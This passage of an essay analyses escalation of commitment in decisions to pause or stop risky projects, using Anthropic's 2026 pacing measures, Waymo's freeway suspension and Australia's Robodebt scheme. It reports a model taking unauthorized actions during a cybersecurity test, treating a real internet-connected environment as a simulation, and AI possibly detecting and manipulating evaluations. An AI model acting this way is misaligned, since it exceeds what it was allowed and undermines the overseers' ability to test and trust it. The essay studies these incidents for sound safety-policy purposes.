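It is hard to tell whether this was escalation. Karnofsky had argued for the change for about a year and thought that waiting until a threshold was near would look worse, which fits a company correcting a badly designed rule. But he also thought a threshold could be near fairly soon, and that is when a company that didn't want to stop would start looking for faults in the rule. Some of those faults were real, but the ambiguity of the tests is only a reason to doubt that a pause would persuade others. It doesn't make the models safer.

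### The pauses that followed

Anthropic did pause later that year, although no rule required it to. Nolan writes that it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both companies' pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic had itself asked for a coordinated way to slow down or pause.

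On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft, and was not responding to an incident. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

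As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei proposes a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days at first. He rejects stopping altogether because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

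Critics think these steps are too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that even if people would lose control of AI only after six more generations of Claude, waiting 14 days each time would gain just 84 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

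| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every company | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The first estimate is much shorter than six weeks because the company's other research continues during the delay. But the delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment, which it could do even if it barely slowed progress.

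A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have spent those weeks on other stages of training anyway. The company could answer by publishing the schedule it had before the decision. The 14-day wait has a different weakness. It leaves time for a review without requiring anything to pass it, and it ends on a fixed date whatever the company has learned.

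### Waymo's freeway rides

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 11 November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several cars had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. The company then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

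California, as an outsider, could order a stop without Waymo's agreement and without having to show that driverless taxis were unsafe in general. It could also stop only the part of the service that had gone wrong. The cars kept running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week, so a mistaken ban would have harmed passengers less than a complete shutdown.

The ban could still be a false stop. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis. If the same were true on freeways, passengers who went back to human drivers would be in more injury crashes. But Waymo opened its freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and the analysis ends in June 2026, so most of those miles were probably on other roads. A low average crash rate is also weak evidence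 of safety in unusual situations, such as a closed lane with people working in it. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls and still had no fix for one of them, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Waymo's earlier decision to resume freeway rides after its first pause is the one most likely to involve escalation. If Waymo had fixed the first problem and tested the repair, and a different problem then appeared, it was right to resume. If the same fault came back, investigators would want to know what standards the cars had to meet before returning to the freeway, and whether anyone outside the company checked that they met them.

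### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was automated but did not use machine learning. It looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records gave annual income, so the system averaged the annual figure across fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her tax record shows A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden that amount every fortnight while she was unemployed. The government told people in her position to repay money they didn't owe unless they could prove what they had earned and when.

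In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its report shows that officials had many chances to stop it.

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law | Put a proposal to the cabinet in 2015 that said no change in the law was needed |
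| From March 2017 | Tribunal decisions held that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Did not appeal, so no court considered the question, and continued |
| 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated | Misled the Ombudsman, the Commission found |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found the practice unlawful | Left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found it unlawful | Stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

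People who had received these demands were already challenging them in the Federal Court when officials stopped. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

The heads of two departments and their ministers could have ended the scheme at any time. Officials could avoid each of several outside checks by not appealing a ruling or not asking for a final version of legal advice, but a lawsuit brought by someone else was much harder to avoid.

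New decision-makers didn't help much either. Four people served as minister for human services between the scheme's approval and its end, but all belonged to the same government, which had counted on the savings. The later ministers also couldn't act on any warnings that nobody had passed on to them.

Robodebt is the clearest case of escalation among the five, though self-justification may not have been the main cause. Ending the scheme would have left a budget shortfall and raised the question of refunds for everyone who had already paid. The government owed that money whether or not it stopped, but it could put off admitting this while the scheme continued. Each new demand increased the amount it would eventually have to repay, which made the admission harder.

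### How these decisions differ from the ones researchers have studied

In most experiments on escalation, stopping affects only the project and the person in charge of it. Executives who withdrew a product didn't make their competitors' products more dangerous, but Anthropic argues that a pause could, by leaving the field to less careful companies.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley illustrates the argument with a hypothetical in which AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic stays in the race and a 60% chance if only its rivals do. Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a pause would persuade the others to slow down, as Häggström and other supporters of stopping hope. If everyone slowed down and the chance of a good outcome rose to 95%, stopping would be the better choice as long as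 it had at least a 57% chance of persuading them.

The answer depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. If AI had a 75% chance of going well without Anthropic, instead of 60%, a 25% chance of persuading the rivals would be enough. Anthropic has to estimate this gap itself, and the valve experiment suggests that people who are enthusiastic about a project will judge it generously. Any company can also argue, at any time, that its rivals would continue. The argument carries more weight from a company that also tries to change its rivals' behaviour, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

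Another difference is that withdrawing a model may harm or anger people who have built their work or habits around it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. Unlike the money already spent on training, these effects on users are a valid reason to hesitate before withdrawing a model. But they grow the longer a faulty product stays on the market, so a company that waits for better evidence will find it harder to act on that evidence.

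Most of the harms in this section have no agreed measure, unlike the deaths a monitoring committee counts or the weapon prices Congress compares with a baseline. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the update. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Careful people could disagree about whether a model had reached it, so their hopes or fears could easily influence the judgment. Waymo's crashes are much easier to count, and so were Robodebt's unlawful debts once a court considered the question.

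AI developers also run most of the tests on their own models. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it commits to independent review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. The reviewers can publish their criticisms but can't block a model. OpenAI let four outside organizations start work inside the company in November 2026, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

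Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may become better at detecting tests and manipulating them. Even independent testers face this problem, which drug researchers don't have because a drug can't tell that it is in a trial. It can also be dangerous for an AI to mistake a real environment for a test. According to Anthropic's account in Nolan's article, Mythos 5 kept treating its surroundings as a simulation during the British test after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

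### Not releasing a model and withdrawing one

A developer that holds a model back knows less about it than one that has released it. Suppose an update gives harmful advice in one of every 5,000 conversations. A trial of 10,000 conversations would produce about two examples, which reviewers could easily miss or dismiss. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, about 100,000 of those conversations would contain harmful advice. The problem would then be obvious, but only because so many people had received the advice.

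Stopping is easier before a release than after it, but the evidence for stopping is weaker. How much this matters depends on how quickly the developer can undo the release. OpenAI took a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't withdraw it, because other people keep their copies.

Shelving a model also doesn't necessarily stop its use, because the developer can keep running it internally, where it may help write code or train its successor. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, and at least one of the two incidents that led Anthropic to pause also happened during a test. To find out what a company has stopped, one has to check both internal and public use of the model.

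### When continuing is escalation

A company that continues with a risky AI model is escalating its commitment only if it had clear evidence that the project was failing and could have stopped. Otherwise, it may be making a reasonable bet, or a selfish one. A bad result later doesn't prove escalation, because reasonable bets can also fail.

Dated internal documents are the best evidence of what the people in charge knew. The Robodebt Royal Commission could compel witnesses and obtain legal advice that the departments had not disclosed. Without that evidence, Robodebt might have looked like an honest disagreement about the law. Nobody has investigated the AI companies' decisions with such powers, and most of what is known about those decisions comes from the companies.

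Investigators would also want to check whether managers changed the standard. It would suggest escalation if managers wrote down before a test that a certain rate of deception would block a release, then raised the limit after the model exceeded it. The evidence would be weaker if they had also changed the test for a reason that applied equally to models that passed. Records of how Anthropic's staff judged each threshold before and after February 2026 could show whether the old policy had influenced their conclusions.

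A company could check a single decision for bias by giving the test results and forecasts to qualified reviewers who had not worked on the model, without telling them how much had been spent on it or what their colleagues had decided. If nearly all the reviewers would hold the model back and the team that built it would release it, the team is probably biased. The product experiment compared executives with outside experts in a similar way. The reviewers would need to know what rivals were doing and how many users depended on the model, or they might recommend stopping only because they were unaware of the downsides.

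Researchers could look directly for the effect of sunk costs by comparing many release decisions. Suppose two models have the same test results and expected future income, but one cost $100 million to train and the other $1 billion. If companies regularly released the more expensive model in such pairs and shelved the cheaper one, past spending would be influencing their decisions.

Researchers would need records of the shelved models for this, including what later tests found. They could also use those records to identify false stops, such as a company shelving a model over a result later traced to a faulty test.
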